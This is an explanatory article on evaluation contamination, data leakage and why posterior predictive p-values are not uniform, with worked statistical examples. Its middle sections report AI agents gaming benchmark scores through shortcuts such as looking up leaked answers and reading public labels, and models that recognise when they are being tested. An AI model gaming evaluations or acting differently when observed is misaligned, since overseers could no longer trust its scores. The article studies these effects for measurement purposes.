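# Evaluation contamination when tuning and test data overlap

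## What does it mean for tuning and test data to overlap?

Evaluation contamination occurs when a test score loses its stated meaning because the model's builders used the test data, or information derived from those data, to build the model. The score may be calculated correctly, but it no longer measures what readers take it to measure, which is nearly always how well the model will do on new cases. Statisticians have discussed the problem for decades, often as "double use of the data". Machine-learning researchers encounter it in benchmarks, the shared collections of test questions used to compare models, and AI safety researchers encounter it when they test whether a system refuses dangerous requests.

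A hypothetical example illustrates most of the problem. A developer wants to stop harmful requests from reaching a chatbot, and she has 20 known bad prompts (a prompt is the text a user types). She writes a filter that blocks any prompt containing a word on a list. Her first list catches 13 of the 20. She reads the other seven, adds a telltale word from each to the list, and runs the filter again. It now catches all 20, and she reports that the filter is 100% accurate on those 20 prompts.

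That is true, but it is almost useless to buyers, who want to know how many of the next 20 bad prompts the filter will catch. She would have kept adding words until the filter caught all 20 prompts, and written the same report, even if her first list had caught none. The best evidence of how the filter will do on new prompts is its first score of 13 out of 20, provided she wrote the first list without looking at the prompts, but she discarded that score.

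### Fitting, tuning and testing

Most models have parameters, the internal numbers that determine how they turn an input into an output. Fitting means using data to set those parameters, and tuning means using data to choose anything else, such as a threshold, the wording of a prompt, a training method, or which of several versions to report. The distinction is not always sharp (the filter's word list could count as either), but it hardly matters for the validity of a test, because both fitting and tuning carry information from the data into the finished system.

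Developers therefore usually divide their data. They fit the model on a training set, tune it on a validation set (or development set), and compute the reported score on a test set. Some authors swap the names "validation" and "test", so it is safer to go by how a developer used a set than by what she called it. A holdout is data that she keeps out of all fitting and tuning until the final check. Once she has tuned against it, it is no longer a holdout, although it is often still called one.

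Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split between training and test data as the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that the split works because a model that is independent of the holdout gets a valid estimate of its true accuracy there, with a confidence interval. They add that people rarely use holdouts this way in practice. People test many models on one holdout and report the best, adjust settings against it, select input variables with it, or use it to decide when to stop training. Each of these makes the model depend on the holdout, so the accuracy estimate is no longer guaranteed to be valid.

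The University of Cambridge's course handbook *Dataset splitting* describes a student who has 1,000 items, trains on 900 and tests on 100. Her method scores 64% against an existing method's 68%, and she is tempted to change a setting and test again. Under the handbook's rule, anyone who might alter the experiment after the first test needs a development set, and the test data should ideally be used only once. On 100 items, each score has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so luck alone could close the four-point gap after a few changes of setting.

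### P-values, uniformity and power

Much of the theory of overlap comes from statistics, where overlap can distort a p-value rather than an accuracy score. Suppose the developer claims that her filter catches 90% of bad prompts, but it misses five of the 20 new ones a tester collects. The tester has to judge whether the result is bad luck or the claim is wrong.

To answer, the tester picks a test statistic, a number computed from the data and chosen so that large values count against the model. Here it is the number of misses. He then works out the null distribution: how that number would vary from sample to sample if the model under test, the null model, were right. With a 10% chance of a miss on each prompt, he would see no misses in about 12% of samples, one in 27%, two in 29%, and so on down. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, define the p-value as the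 probability, under a reference distribution of this kind, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one:

p = Pr( t(X) ≥ t(x_obs) )

where t is the test statistic, X stands for data that the null model might produce and x_obs for the data actually in hand. For five misses out of 20 it comes to 0.043.

Many researchers reject a model when p is 0.05 or less, expecting this rule to reject a correct model 5% of the time. That is true only if a correct model's p-values are uniform, meaning spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% of them below 0.05 and 30% below 0.30. They are uniform when the model is fully specified and the statistic is continuous, because the p-value falls below 0.05 exactly when the statistic lands in the top 5% of its own distribution. *Randomized Predictive P-values* (2017) gives the underlying theorem that if a continuous variable Y has the cumulative distribution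 function F, then F(Y) is uniform on (0,1). Counts move in steps, so the rejection rate can be slightly below 5%. Four misses give a p-value of 0.133 and five give 0.043, with nothing in between, so the 5% rule rejects a true claim 4.3% of the time.

A p-value doesn't have to be uniform under a right model, but its distribution has to be known. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, compare uniformity to a temperature scale. Either Celsius or Fahrenheit will do, but nobody can interpret "30 degrees" without knowing which is meant. They call a p-value conservative when small values occur less often under a right model than a uniform distribution implies, and anticonservative when they occur more often. An anticonservative p-value leads analysts to reject good models. A conservative one leads them to keep models that fit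 the data badly, which is probably the worse mistake in a safety setting. Both problems can arise when the analyst must estimate the model's unknown parameters from the same data. The best-known case is the posterior predictive p-value. According to *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026), applied statisticians tend to read it as if it were uniform, though often it is not.

Power is the probability that a check rejects a model that is wrong. Suppose the tester rejects the claim that the filter catches 90% of bad prompts whenever he sees five or more misses. If the filter actually catches 70%, he will reject the claim in 76% of samples, so the check's power is 76%. If it catches 80%, the power is only 37%.

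If he runs the same check on the developer's original 20 prompts, which were used to tune the filter, the number of misses is necessarily zero. The p-value is therefore 1, whether the filter catches 90% of the world's bad prompts or 9%. The check has zero power because it never rejects the claim, even when the claim is false.

A second use of the data does this kind of harm when the fitted model depends on a particular aspect of the data and the analyst then checks the model against that same aspect. Evans (2007) gives this as the intuitive meaning of "double use of the data" in *Comment*, a reply to a paper on checking Bayesian models, and complains that people use the phrase too freely. Computing two things from one data set is harmless in itself. The developer could use her 20 prompts to measure how many milliseconds the filter takes, since she did not choose her words with speed in mind,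 but she cannot use them to measure how many bad prompts it catches.

### Three degrees of reuse

Overlap is any use of test data, or of information derived from them, in fitting or tuning. Different degrees of overlap undermine different conclusions that a score would otherwise support.

The simplest form of overlap is fitting a model on the test items themselves, as with the word list. A model with enough capacity can memorize the right answers and score high even if it has no skill, so the score no longer indicates how well it would do on new cases.

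Tuning on test scores is less visible. Suppose the developer writes ten word lists from other material without reading the 20 test prompts, runs each list against them and reports the best result. The winning list won partly because it was good and partly because it happened to suit these 20 prompts, so the reported score includes some luck. The score still gives some information about new cases, but it tends to be too high, and the usual confidence interval contains the true value less often than it should. If the developer had fixed the ten lists in advance, a statistician could correct for the choice. Dwork and colleagues point out that the simple corrections fail when each new attempt depends on how the earlier ones scored, and people normally tune this way.

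Careful researchers can accidentally let tuning and test data overlap slightly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can tell a transcript of a test from a transcript of ordinary use. For each model, they searched all 21,699 possible sets of up to five questions from a pool of 20 for the one that best drew out this ability, using a fifth of the transcripts set aside for calibration. They also checked, on a smaller sample, that the chosen questions worked on transcripts outside the calibration set. But their main scores cover the full collection, apparently including the calibration set. The effect is probably small, because the other four fifths of the transcripts weren't used to choose the questions.

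The mildest degree of overlap is a shared narrow source. Suppose the developer asks the person who wrote her 20 tuning prompts for 20 more, and the filter catches 19. This counts as overlap even though nobody has touched the test items, because the tuning prompts carry information about this author's vocabulary and idea of a harmful request that they don't carry about anyone else's. The 95% is a fair estimate for that author's prompts, but not for other people's. Slides from a 2021 course on the site mlfoundations distinguish between internal validity, which is whether a result holds on new data from the same source, and external validity, which is whether it carries over to other test distributions or other problems. Sharing a source leaves internal validity intact but damages external validity, so the 95% would not apply to an attacker who misspells every word on the list.

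Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built artificial prediction tasks that isolate close relatives of all three degrees. They set seven AI agents, systems that work through a job of many steps on their own, to raise a public test score, and then rescored each solution on a hidden set from which they had removed the shortcut. In one task every public test row had near-copies in the training set with exactly the same answer, so an agent could look the answer up. In another, training and test rows came from the same entities, such as one user or one device, and the value to predict had the form

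y = βᵀx + b_e + noise

where βᵀx is a pattern that any model can learn from the features x, and b_e is an offset peculiar to entity e and unrelated to the features. An agent that averages an entity's known values captures b_e and predicts very well for that entity, and the trick is useless for an entity it has not met. In a third task the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50%, and any gain had to come from reading the public labels or from repeated scoring against them.

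Two language models, acting as judges, classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting a shortcut. On the coin-flip task, accuracy in these runs fell by a median of 25 percentage points between the public and the hidden set, compared with half a point in the other runs. On the two other tasks, the prediction error rose by a median of 1.005, compared with 0.012. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could see the hidden scores, so the gaps do not independently confirm the judges' verdicts. The design is still a clear demonstration because the experimenters knew in advance which part of each public score could not carry over to the hidden set. Researchers lack this knowledge for real test sets, and those who classify contamination in real benchmarks use finer categories, with five types in one taxonomy.

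### Two failures that are not overlap

A test can also go wrong when the developer has kept tuning and test data separate, for example if the system finds the answers while taking the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web before they answer, using six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in one older set, MedMCQA, the agent they mainly studied retrieved a page that contained both the question and its answer. It got more than 95% of those questions right. The effect on overall scores was smaller. The largest inflation they report is about four percentage points, but that estimate comes from a set of only 149 questions and assumes that questions with and without leakage were equally hard.

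An agent that can look up the answer pages during a test creates a problem much like overlap, because in both cases the model gets the right answer in a way that won't be possible in real use. The causes are different, and so are most of the remedies. Blocking the agent's access to those pages stops the leak, but it doesn't help if the developer has already trained the model on the test questions. A private set of new questions protects against both problems.

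The other failure occurs when a system recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Li and colleagues found that all 12 models they examined could distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could make the same distinction from the model's internal activity.

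Here the test items can be entirely new and the score can accurately record what the system did, but the system may behave differently in use. Fresh items do not fix this if they still look like a test. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise a test and deliberately did not study whether they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models which say they are under test behave much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

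## How much better does a model look on the data it was fitted to?

The word-list filter was an extreme case, because the developer kept editing it until it made no mistakes on her 20 prompts. Most models can't match their data that closely. A straight line through 100 scattered points misses nearly all of them, although it usually misses them by less than it will miss the next 100. Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, worked out how much less. He called a model's error on its own fitting data the apparent error. This double use of the data tends to make it too low, and the average shortfall is the optimism:

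optimism = expected error on new data − expected error on the data used for fitting

### The covariance formula

Suppose an analyst records n responses, y_1 to y_n, at known inputs. Each response is a true mean plus random noise with variance σ². She fits a model, which gives a prediction ŷ_i for each response, and she measures error by the squared difference. She then records a second response, z_i, at every input. It has the same mean as y_i but new noise, and she doesn't use it in the fit. For each point, the error on the new response minus the error on the old one is

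(z_i − ŷ_i)² − (y_i − ŷ_i)² = z_i² − y_i² + 2y_iŷ_i − 2z_iŷ_i

On average z_i² and y_i² cancel, because the two responses have the same distribution. The prediction does not depend on z_i, so the average of z_iŷ_i is the product of their separate averages. The same isn't true of y_i, which helped to determine ŷ_i. What remains is twice the covariance of y_i and ŷ_i, and averaging over the n points gives

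optimism = (2/n) × [Cov(y_1, ŷ_1) + … + Cov(y_n, ŷ_n)]

The covariance measures how closely a prediction follows the noise in its own observation. If a response is too high by chance, fitting pulls the prediction up towards it, which makes the model look more accurate on that response without helping it on a new one. Optimism is zero for a model that ignores the data. A model that reproduces every observation has zero apparent error but an error of 2σ² on new responses, since it predicts one noisy measurement with another.

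Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) explain in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that the optimism of ordinary linear regression is exactly 2pσ²/n, where p is the number of fitted parameters, σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of observations. If the linear model is right, and there are 100 observations, 20 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the optimism is 0.4. The expected error is 0.8 on the fitted data and 1.2 on new responses at the same inputs. A model with the true coefficients would have an expected error of 1 on both, because the noise can't be predicted. The fitted model therefore appears to have 20% less error than the best possible model, although it has 20% more on new responses.

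New cases usually have new inputs too, which makes regression errors larger still. If the inputs are normally distributed, the expected error in the example is about 1.25 by Rosset and Tibshirani's formula. With 50 parameters instead of 20, the apparent error falls to 0.5 while the error on new cases rises to about 2.0.

With few parameters and plenty of data, the bias can be too small to matter. Efron used a two-parameter model to predict the success of 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player from the distance of the kick. The model got 31 of the 100 wrong, and he estimated the optimism at only 1.2 percentage points. When he fitted the same model to a random 20 of the kicks, it got eight wrong and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points. In 100 simulated trials of 20 observations each, where he knew the true error rate, the apparent error averaged 25.4% and the true error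 34.2%. But optimism is an average, and the apparent error was lower than the true error in only about 80% of the trials.

An analyst can sometimes correct for optimism without collecting new data. In linear regression, she adds 2pσ²/n to the apparent error, which gives Mallows's Cp. She needs a good estimate of the noise variance σ² and a correct count of the parameters p, which can be difficult to get. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) recounts how Efron later defined the degrees of freedom of a whole modelling procedure as the sum of the covariances between observed and fitted values, divided by σ². For a regression on inputs chosen in advance, this equals the number of parameters.

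The number is different if the analyst uses the responses to choose the inputs. Suppose she has 50 uncorrelated inputs, none of them related to the response, and keeps the one that fits best. She reports a model with one parameter, but if the noise is normal, the procedure has about 6.5 degrees of freedom, so it produces as much optimism as six or seven parameters chosen in advance. The lasso, a regression method that drops some inputs and shrinks the coefficients of the rest, is an exception. Rosset and Tibshirani note that with normal noise its optimism depends only on the average number of inputs that remain.

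### Goodness-of-fit tests

Analysts use goodness-of-fit tests to judge whether data could have come from a given distribution. If they first fit the distribution to the same data, the fitted curve lies closer to the sample than the true curve would. The test statistic then tends to be too small, so the critical values in the usual tables no longer apply.

For the chi-square test, the analyst sorts the observations into k cells, compares the observed count O in each cell with the count E expected under the model, and adds up (O − E)²/E. If she specified the model in advance and has a large sample, the null distribution is chi-square with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In the 1920s, R. A. Fisher showed that the distribution has one fewer degree of freedom for each parameter she estimates from the cell counts. With ten cells and two estimated parameters, the 5% threshold is 14.07 instead of 16.92.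 An analyst who forgets this adjustment will reject a correct model only 1.8% of the time.

In 1954, Chernoff and Lehmann described a common case where Fisher's rule fails. Most people estimate the mean and variance from the raw observations, before sorting them into cells. These estimates fit the sample, but they don't bring the cell counts as close to expectation as possible, so they reduce the discrepancy by less than the rule assumes. The null distribution then lies between chi-square with seven degrees of freedom and chi-square with nine. An analyst who applies Fisher's threshold of 14.07 will reject a correct model between 5% and 12% of the time. The standard correction for using the data twice can therefore be too large, which makes the test anticonservative.

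The effect is much larger in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap, across all values, between the share of the sample at or below a value and the share the model implies. When the analyst specifies the model in advance, the 5% critical value is about 1.36/√n, where n is the sample size. But most people who test for normality estimate the mean and variance from the sample. Lilliefors simulated this in 1967 by drawing normal samples, fitting a normal curve to each and recording the gap. The critical value fell to about 0.89/√n.

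With 100 observations, a gap of 0.089 is therefore enough to reject normality, whereas the standard table requires 0.136. An analyst who uses the standard table will expect to reject normal data in one sample in 20, but will actually do so in well under one in 1,000. She will also accept many samples that are not normal. Dallal and Wilkinson (1986), in *An Analytic Approximation to the Distribution of Lilliefors's Test Statistic for Normality*, later corrected Lilliefors's simulated values and fitted a simple formula to the tail probabilities below 0.10.

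One table is enough here because the null distribution of the gap does not depend on the true mean and variance. For many other models it does depend on the unknown parameters, so no single table works for all parameter values. Bayesian checks of fitted models have a version of this problem.

### Selecting features before cross-validation

In all these cases the analyst knowingly tests a model on the data it was fitted to. The problem is easier to miss when she splits the data properly but does one step of the work before the split.

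Cross-validation is the usual way to test a model when data are scarce. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. In the leave-one-out version, each part is a single case. The resulting error estimate is nearly unbiased, provided that the analyst repeats every label-dependent step in each round, using only the training parts.

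Around 2000, several groups reported that they could classify tissue samples almost without error from the activity of two or three genes, which they had picked using all of their samples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the datasets. One covered 2,000 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 of them tumours. When they picked three genes on all the samples and then cross-validated the classifier, they got an error rate of 6.5%, in line with the published result. When they repeated the gene selection inside each round of cross-validation, the estimated error was about 15% for rules with more than seven genes. For the other dataset, which had 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes, the error rose from zero to around 5%.

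They then shuffled the tumour and normal labels of the colon samples at random, so that the genes carried no information about the labels, and did this 20 times. With gene selection outside the cross-validation, the average error was close to zero for 128 selected genes and around 10% for eight. With selection inside, it was between 40% and 45%, about what one would expect from predictions unrelated to the labels.

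The cause is the same as with the 50 useless inputs. With 2,000 genes and only 62 samples, some genes will match even shuffled labels by luck. They also match the held-out sample's label, because they were selected using that label. Repeating the selection without the held-out sample in each round removes this advantage, although it usually produces a largely different set of genes each time. The corrected estimate therefore evaluates the method of choosing genes and building a classifier, more than any particular list of genes.

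### How much different kinds of leakage matter

Machine-learning researchers usually call this sort of overlap data leakage. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured five kinds of leakage under identical conditions and grouped them into three classes, according to what reaches the model from the test set:

- **Inputs without labels.** In one faulty version, the analyst rescales each column using the mean and variance of the full dataset. In another, she fills gaps with medians from the full dataset.
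- **Labels.** She selects features using all the labels, or uses them for target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome of the rows in that category.
- **Whole observations.** Copies of test rows, with their labels, end up in the training set.

Sharma used six public datasets and two synthetic ones, three model types and five random train-test splits. For each combination he ran a clean version and a faulty version on the same split, which made 600 pairs. He did no tuning because it would have added another source of bias. He scored the models by AUROC, which here measures how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones. The table gives the change in AUROC in percentage points.

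| Mistake | What reaches the model | Mean inflation | 95% interval | Datasets with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on all data | Labels | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 | 8 of 8 |
| Feature selection on all data | Labels | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 | 7 of 8 |
| Copies of test rows in training | Whole observations | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 | 7 of 8 |
| Rescaling on all data | Inputs only | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 4 of 8 |
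| Filling gaps on all data | Inputs only | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 | 2 of 8 |

The averages partly reflect how much leakage Sharma chose to introduce. He copied 20% of the test rows, added between 150 and 300 columns of noise before selecting features, and invented a meaningless category with about five rows per value for the target encoding. A real project could have far more or far less leakage, so the ranking of the three harmful mistakes is not very reliable. The contrast between them and the two harmless ones is more convincing.

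Target encoding also directly demonstrates Efron's point about observations and their own predictions. If a category has c rows, each test row's label makes up roughly 1/c of the number that later helps to predict it. Sharma varied c for one type of model, logistic regression, and found inflation of 5.87 points with two rows per category, 2.87 with five, 1.24 with ten and 0.61 with fifty.

The effect varied widely between datasets. Target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where the clean models averaged an AUROC of 0.703, but only 0.01 on a dataset of wines, where they averaged 0.997 and had almost no room to improve. Ambroise and McLachlan saw something similar in the colon data when they removed six samples whose labels other researchers had questioned. The estimated bias nearly disappeared because few difficult cases were left to get wrong.

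*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reached similar conclusions from 2,047 datasets rather than eight. Rescaling on all the data had no measurable effect on average. Target encoding, this time on the datasets' own categories, added 2.1 points. Feature selection before the split added only 0.1 points on 72 datasets with fewer features than rows, but it added 1.8 points on 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows. Gene-expression data have dozens of features per row, which probably explains why the bias was so much larger there.

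Sharma cites theoretical work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that even steps that ignore the labels can bias cross-validation, in either direction. He advises splitting the data first and fitting every step on the training data alone, and standard software makes this easy.

The harm from duplicates depends on how well the model can memorize individual rows. In Sharma's tests, duplicates added 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression. Roth found that decision trees without a size limit gained 1.1 points more than logistic regression when he duplicated 5% of rows, and 6.4 points more at 30%. Analysts can accidentally create such duplicates when they copy rows of a rare class to balance a dataset before splitting it. Roth put the resulting inflation at 24.7 points for samples of 50 rows and 6.9 points for samples of 2,000.

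Related rows can inflate test scores even when they are not copies. If fraud patterns change from month to month, a random split lets the model train on cases from the same weeks as the test cases, which it could not do in real use. Roth compared random splits with splits that always train on the past and test on the future, using 14 datasets with genuine timestamps and allowing for differences in the amount of training data. The random splits scored 2.3 points higher on average. That average is unreliable, because the random splits scored higher on only eight of the 14 datasets, and a credit card fraud dataset showed a 12-point gap in a subsample of 20,000 rows. On the full 284,000 rows, the gap was 1.3 points.

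## Why are posterior predictive p-values not uniform?

Data leakage is usually accidental, but posterior predictive checks reuse data by design. The analyst fits a model to the data, simulates new data from the fitted model, and compares the simulations with the original data. According to *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025), this is currently the most common technique for finding faults in Bayesian models. It is also useful for studying overlap, because in simple models one can calculate exactly how the reuse affects the p-value.

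### How the check works

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown parameter θ is before the analyst sees any data. The analyst then uses the data to update the prior to a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. Suppose a developer considers every catch rate between 0 and 100% equally plausible for her filter, which then catches 13 of 20 prompts. Her posterior for the catch rate has a mean of 64%, with 95% of the probability between roughly 43% and 82%.

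The posterior predictive distribution describes what new data should look like, given the old data. To sample from it, she draws a catch rate from the posterior and simulates 20 prompts at that rate. The number caught has a standard deviation of 2.9, compared with 2.2 if she knew the rate was 64%. The extra spread comes from her uncertainty about the rate.

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, credit Guttman with introducing checks based on this distribution in 1967, and Rubin with their formal Bayesian definition in 1984. The analyst proceeds as follows:

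1. She fits the model to the observed data, y_obs, and draws a value of θ from the posterior.
2. She simulates a replicated data set, y_rep, of the same size from the model with that θ.
3. She computes a test statistic T, such as the mean or the largest value, on the replicated data.
4. She repeats this thousands of times and finds the share of replicated data sets in which T is at least as large as in the observed data.

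That share is the posterior predictive p-value:

p = Pr( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_obs) | y_obs )

Gelman and colleagues applied the check to deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64. Their model required the death rate to rise with age along a convex curve, one that gets steeper. They used a chi-square statistic to measure the distance between the data and the best curve of this kind, and the result was 29.3. About 10% of 1,000 simulated data sets were at least that far from their own best curves. They recommend plotting the simulations as well as reporting the p-value, and their plot showed that the model fitted worst at the oldest ages.

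Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, break any predictive check into a distribution to simulate from, a statistic, and a data set to compare with the simulations. A posterior predictive check uses the same data set to produce the distribution and to compare with the simulations, so they describe its p-values as uncalibrated.

If the analyst knew θ, she could compute an ordinary p-value, p_θ, which would be uniform if the model were right. She doesn't know θ, so she averages p_θ over the posterior to get the posterior predictive p-value. *Posterior Predictive p-Values* (Meng, 1994) describes this as the posterior mean of a classical p-value. The posterior gives the most weight to values of θ that explain the data well. If the statistic is something the fit has matched, such as the sample mean, p_θ is not close to 0 or 1 at those values.

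She could avoid the problem by simulating from the prior instead, as Box proposed in 1980. The resulting p-value is uniform if both the prior and the model are right and the statistic is continuous. However, this requires a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1. *Asymptotically well-calibrated Bayesian p-value using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* (2025) notes that the posterior predictive version needs only a proper posterior. An analyst with little prior information can therefore use a flat prior, which gives every value of θ from minus infinity to infinity the same weight.

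### The normal mean, worked in full

Suppose the analyst has n independent observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. Her prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and her test statistic is the sample mean ȳ. It helps to define

w = nτ² / (1 + nτ²)

which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the fit follows the data. The posterior is then

θ | y ~ N( wȳ, w/n )

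A replicated sample mean varies around θ with variance 1/n, and adding the two variances gives its posterior predictive distribution:

ȳ_rep | y ~ N( wȳ, (1+w)/n )

The p-value is the probability that ȳ_rep is at least ȳ. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, this is

p = 1 − Φ(z), where z = (1−w)√n ȳ / √(1+w)

To find how p varies when the model is right, imagine drawing θ from the prior and then data from the model, over and over. The sample mean has mean 0 and variance τ² + 1/n, which equals 1/(n(1−w)). It follows that

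Var(z) = [(1−w)² / (1+w)] × [1/(1−w)] = (1−w) / (1+w)

The p-value is uniform only if z has variance 1, which requires w = 0. For any larger w, the fit pulls the predicted mean towards the observed mean, so the gap between them has variance (1−w)/n, which is less than the 1/n it would have if θ were known. Uncertainty about θ also increases the variance of the predictive distribution from 1/n to (1+w)/n. Both effects reduce the variance of z, so the p-values bunch around one half.

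| w | nτ² | Variance of z | Middle 95% of p-values | How often p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (θ known in advance) | 0 | 1 | 0.025 to 0.975 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.04 to 0.96 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.87 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.33 to 0.67 | less than once in a trillion |
| 1 (flat prior) | infinite | 0 | always 0.5 | never |

The prior doesn't have to be very vague for the check to fail. With a prior variance of 1, one observation gives w = 0.5 and nine give w = 0.9. More data make the check worse, because the posterior mean follows the sample mean more closely. With a flat prior, the predictive distribution is centred exactly on the observed mean, so p is 0.5 whatever the data are. The check then has no power, like the test of the word-list filter on its own 20 prompts.

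Gelman (2013) gives an extreme example in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values whose distributions are far from uniform*, with one observation and a prior whose standard deviation is 100. An observation of 500 is five standard deviations from what the prior predicts, and Box's prior-based p-value is about 3 in 10 million. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, and the observation would have to be about 28,000 to bring it down to 0.025. Statisticians disagree about whether 0.486 is a bad answer, since the posterior is sensible here, but the posterior predictive p-value is clearly not uniformly distributed.

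### Statistics that the fit has not matched

Now suppose the analyst keeps the same data, model and prior, but changes the statistic to the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean:

S = (y_1 − ȳ)² + … + (y_n − ȳ)²

If the model is right, S has a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom for every value of θ, because adding the same constant to every observation leaves S unchanged. Every θ she draws from the posterior therefore gives the same reference distribution and the same p_θ, so averaging p_θ over the posterior has no effect. The p-value is exactly uniform, even though she has used every observation twice.

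This check can also detect a wrong variance. If the true variance is 2 instead of 1 and she has 50 observations, S will average 98 instead of the 49 the model predicts, and the check will nearly always reject the model. The check on the sample mean would still give a p-value of about 0.5 with a vague prior.

Evans's account of double use implies that the statistic must not be something the fit has already matched. Whether the fit has matched it depends on the model as well as the statistic. If the analyst also treats the variance as unknown and estimates it from the same data, with the usual flat prior on its logarithm, the ratio of the replicated S to the observed S has an F distribution with n − 1 and n − 1 degrees of freedom. This ratio is above 1 exactly half the time, so the p-value for S, which was uniform when the variance was known, is always 0.5. She would have to use a feature that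 neither parameter can adjust, such as the sample's skewness, which Gelman gives as an example of a statistic whose p-value stays uniform.

A quantity is pivotal if its distribution is the same for every value of the parameters. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, say that posterior predictive p-values concentrate near one half unless the measure is pivotal. This exception holds for statistics computed from the data alone, but it can fail for measures that also depend on θ, which Meng, and Gelman and colleagues, allow.

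*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* shows why with an example that uses the distance between the sample mean and θ. This distance has the same distribution for every θ. The analyst doesn't know θ, so she can't compute the observed distance and has to average over posterior values of θ instead. Those values lie close to the sample mean because she fitted them to it. With ten observations and a prior variance of 1, the p-value cannot exceed 0.515, and most of its values lie between 0.25 and that maximum. With a flat prior, it is always 0.5.

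The same data can pass or fail a check depending on whether the analyst uses a fitted or an averaged measure. Gelman and colleagues consider a linear model with 200 parameters and 250 observations, where the chi-square distance from the data to the best-fitting model is 80. If the model is right, this distance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so 80 clearly indicates misfit, with a p-value below 0.005. If the analyst instead measures the distance to each θ drawn from a flat posterior, the standard deviation of the reference distribution rises to 30. The 80 is then only one standard deviation above the mean, and the p-value is about 0.16. Gelman and colleagues suggest that the misfit may be too small to matter for practical conclusions. But when the model is right, the averaged check at the 5% level rejects fewer than one data set in 10,000.

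Many analysts prefer to check observations one by one, by locating each in its own predictive distribution. Tesso and Vehtari explain that including an observation in the fit pulls its predictive distribution towards it and its p-value towards one half. For the normal mean with a flat prior, the formula from the previous section still holds, with w = 1/n, because each observation contributes 1/n of the sample mean that predicts it. A 5% check on one observation rejects 3.5% of the time in a sample of ten and 4.8% in a sample of 100. Unlike the check on the mean, this check gets closer to its nominal rate as the sample grows.

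The same calculation connects the p-value to optimism. The earlier regression example had 100 observations and 20 parameters. If all the observations have equal influence on the fit and the prior is flat, the gap between a response and its prediction has variance 0.8, the expected error on the fitted data. The response's predictive distribution has variance 1.2, the expected error on new responses. The variance of z is 0.8/1.2, so a 5% check rejects about 2.2% of the time. The p-values bunch because the analyst compares an error on fitted data with the spread expected on new data.

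In more complicated models, the analyst often can't tell how much the fit has influenced the statistic. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* discusses a textbook's check of a normal distribution fitted to 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made in 1882 of the time light takes to travel 7,442 metres. The textbook first used the smallest measurement as the statistic, which exposed two obvious outliers. It then compared the upper and lower sides of the distribution, leaving out the extremes, and got a p-value of 0.26, or 0.208 in a much longer simulation. The textbook concluded that chance could easily explain any asymmetry. That conclusion treats p-values from a correct model as uniform, but if nearly all of them fell between 0.3 and 0.7, a value of 0.208 would be surprising.

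### How far from uniform can they be?

Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson (2018) give an exact answer in *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order*. They assume a proper prior, a continuous measure of misfit, and data that really do come from the prior and the model. The p-value P is then less variable than a uniform variable U in the convex order, which means that

E[h(P)] ≤ E[h(U)] for every convex function h

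whenever the averages exist. Since h(x) = x and h(x) = −x are both convex, P and U must have the same mean, one half. Since squared distance from the mean is convex too, the variance of P can't exceed 1/12, the variance of a uniform variable.

Meng proved this in 1994. If the analyst knew θ, her p-value would be uniform. The posterior predictive p-value is the average of that uniform quantity given the data, and averaging can only pull values towards the middle. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson proved the converse, that every distribution satisfying the condition is the distribution of some posterior predictive p-value. These distributions range from uniform to arbitrarily concentrated around one half.

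Being less variable overall does not guarantee fewer small values. Meng showed that when the model is right

Pr( P ≤ α ) ≤ 2α for every α up to one half

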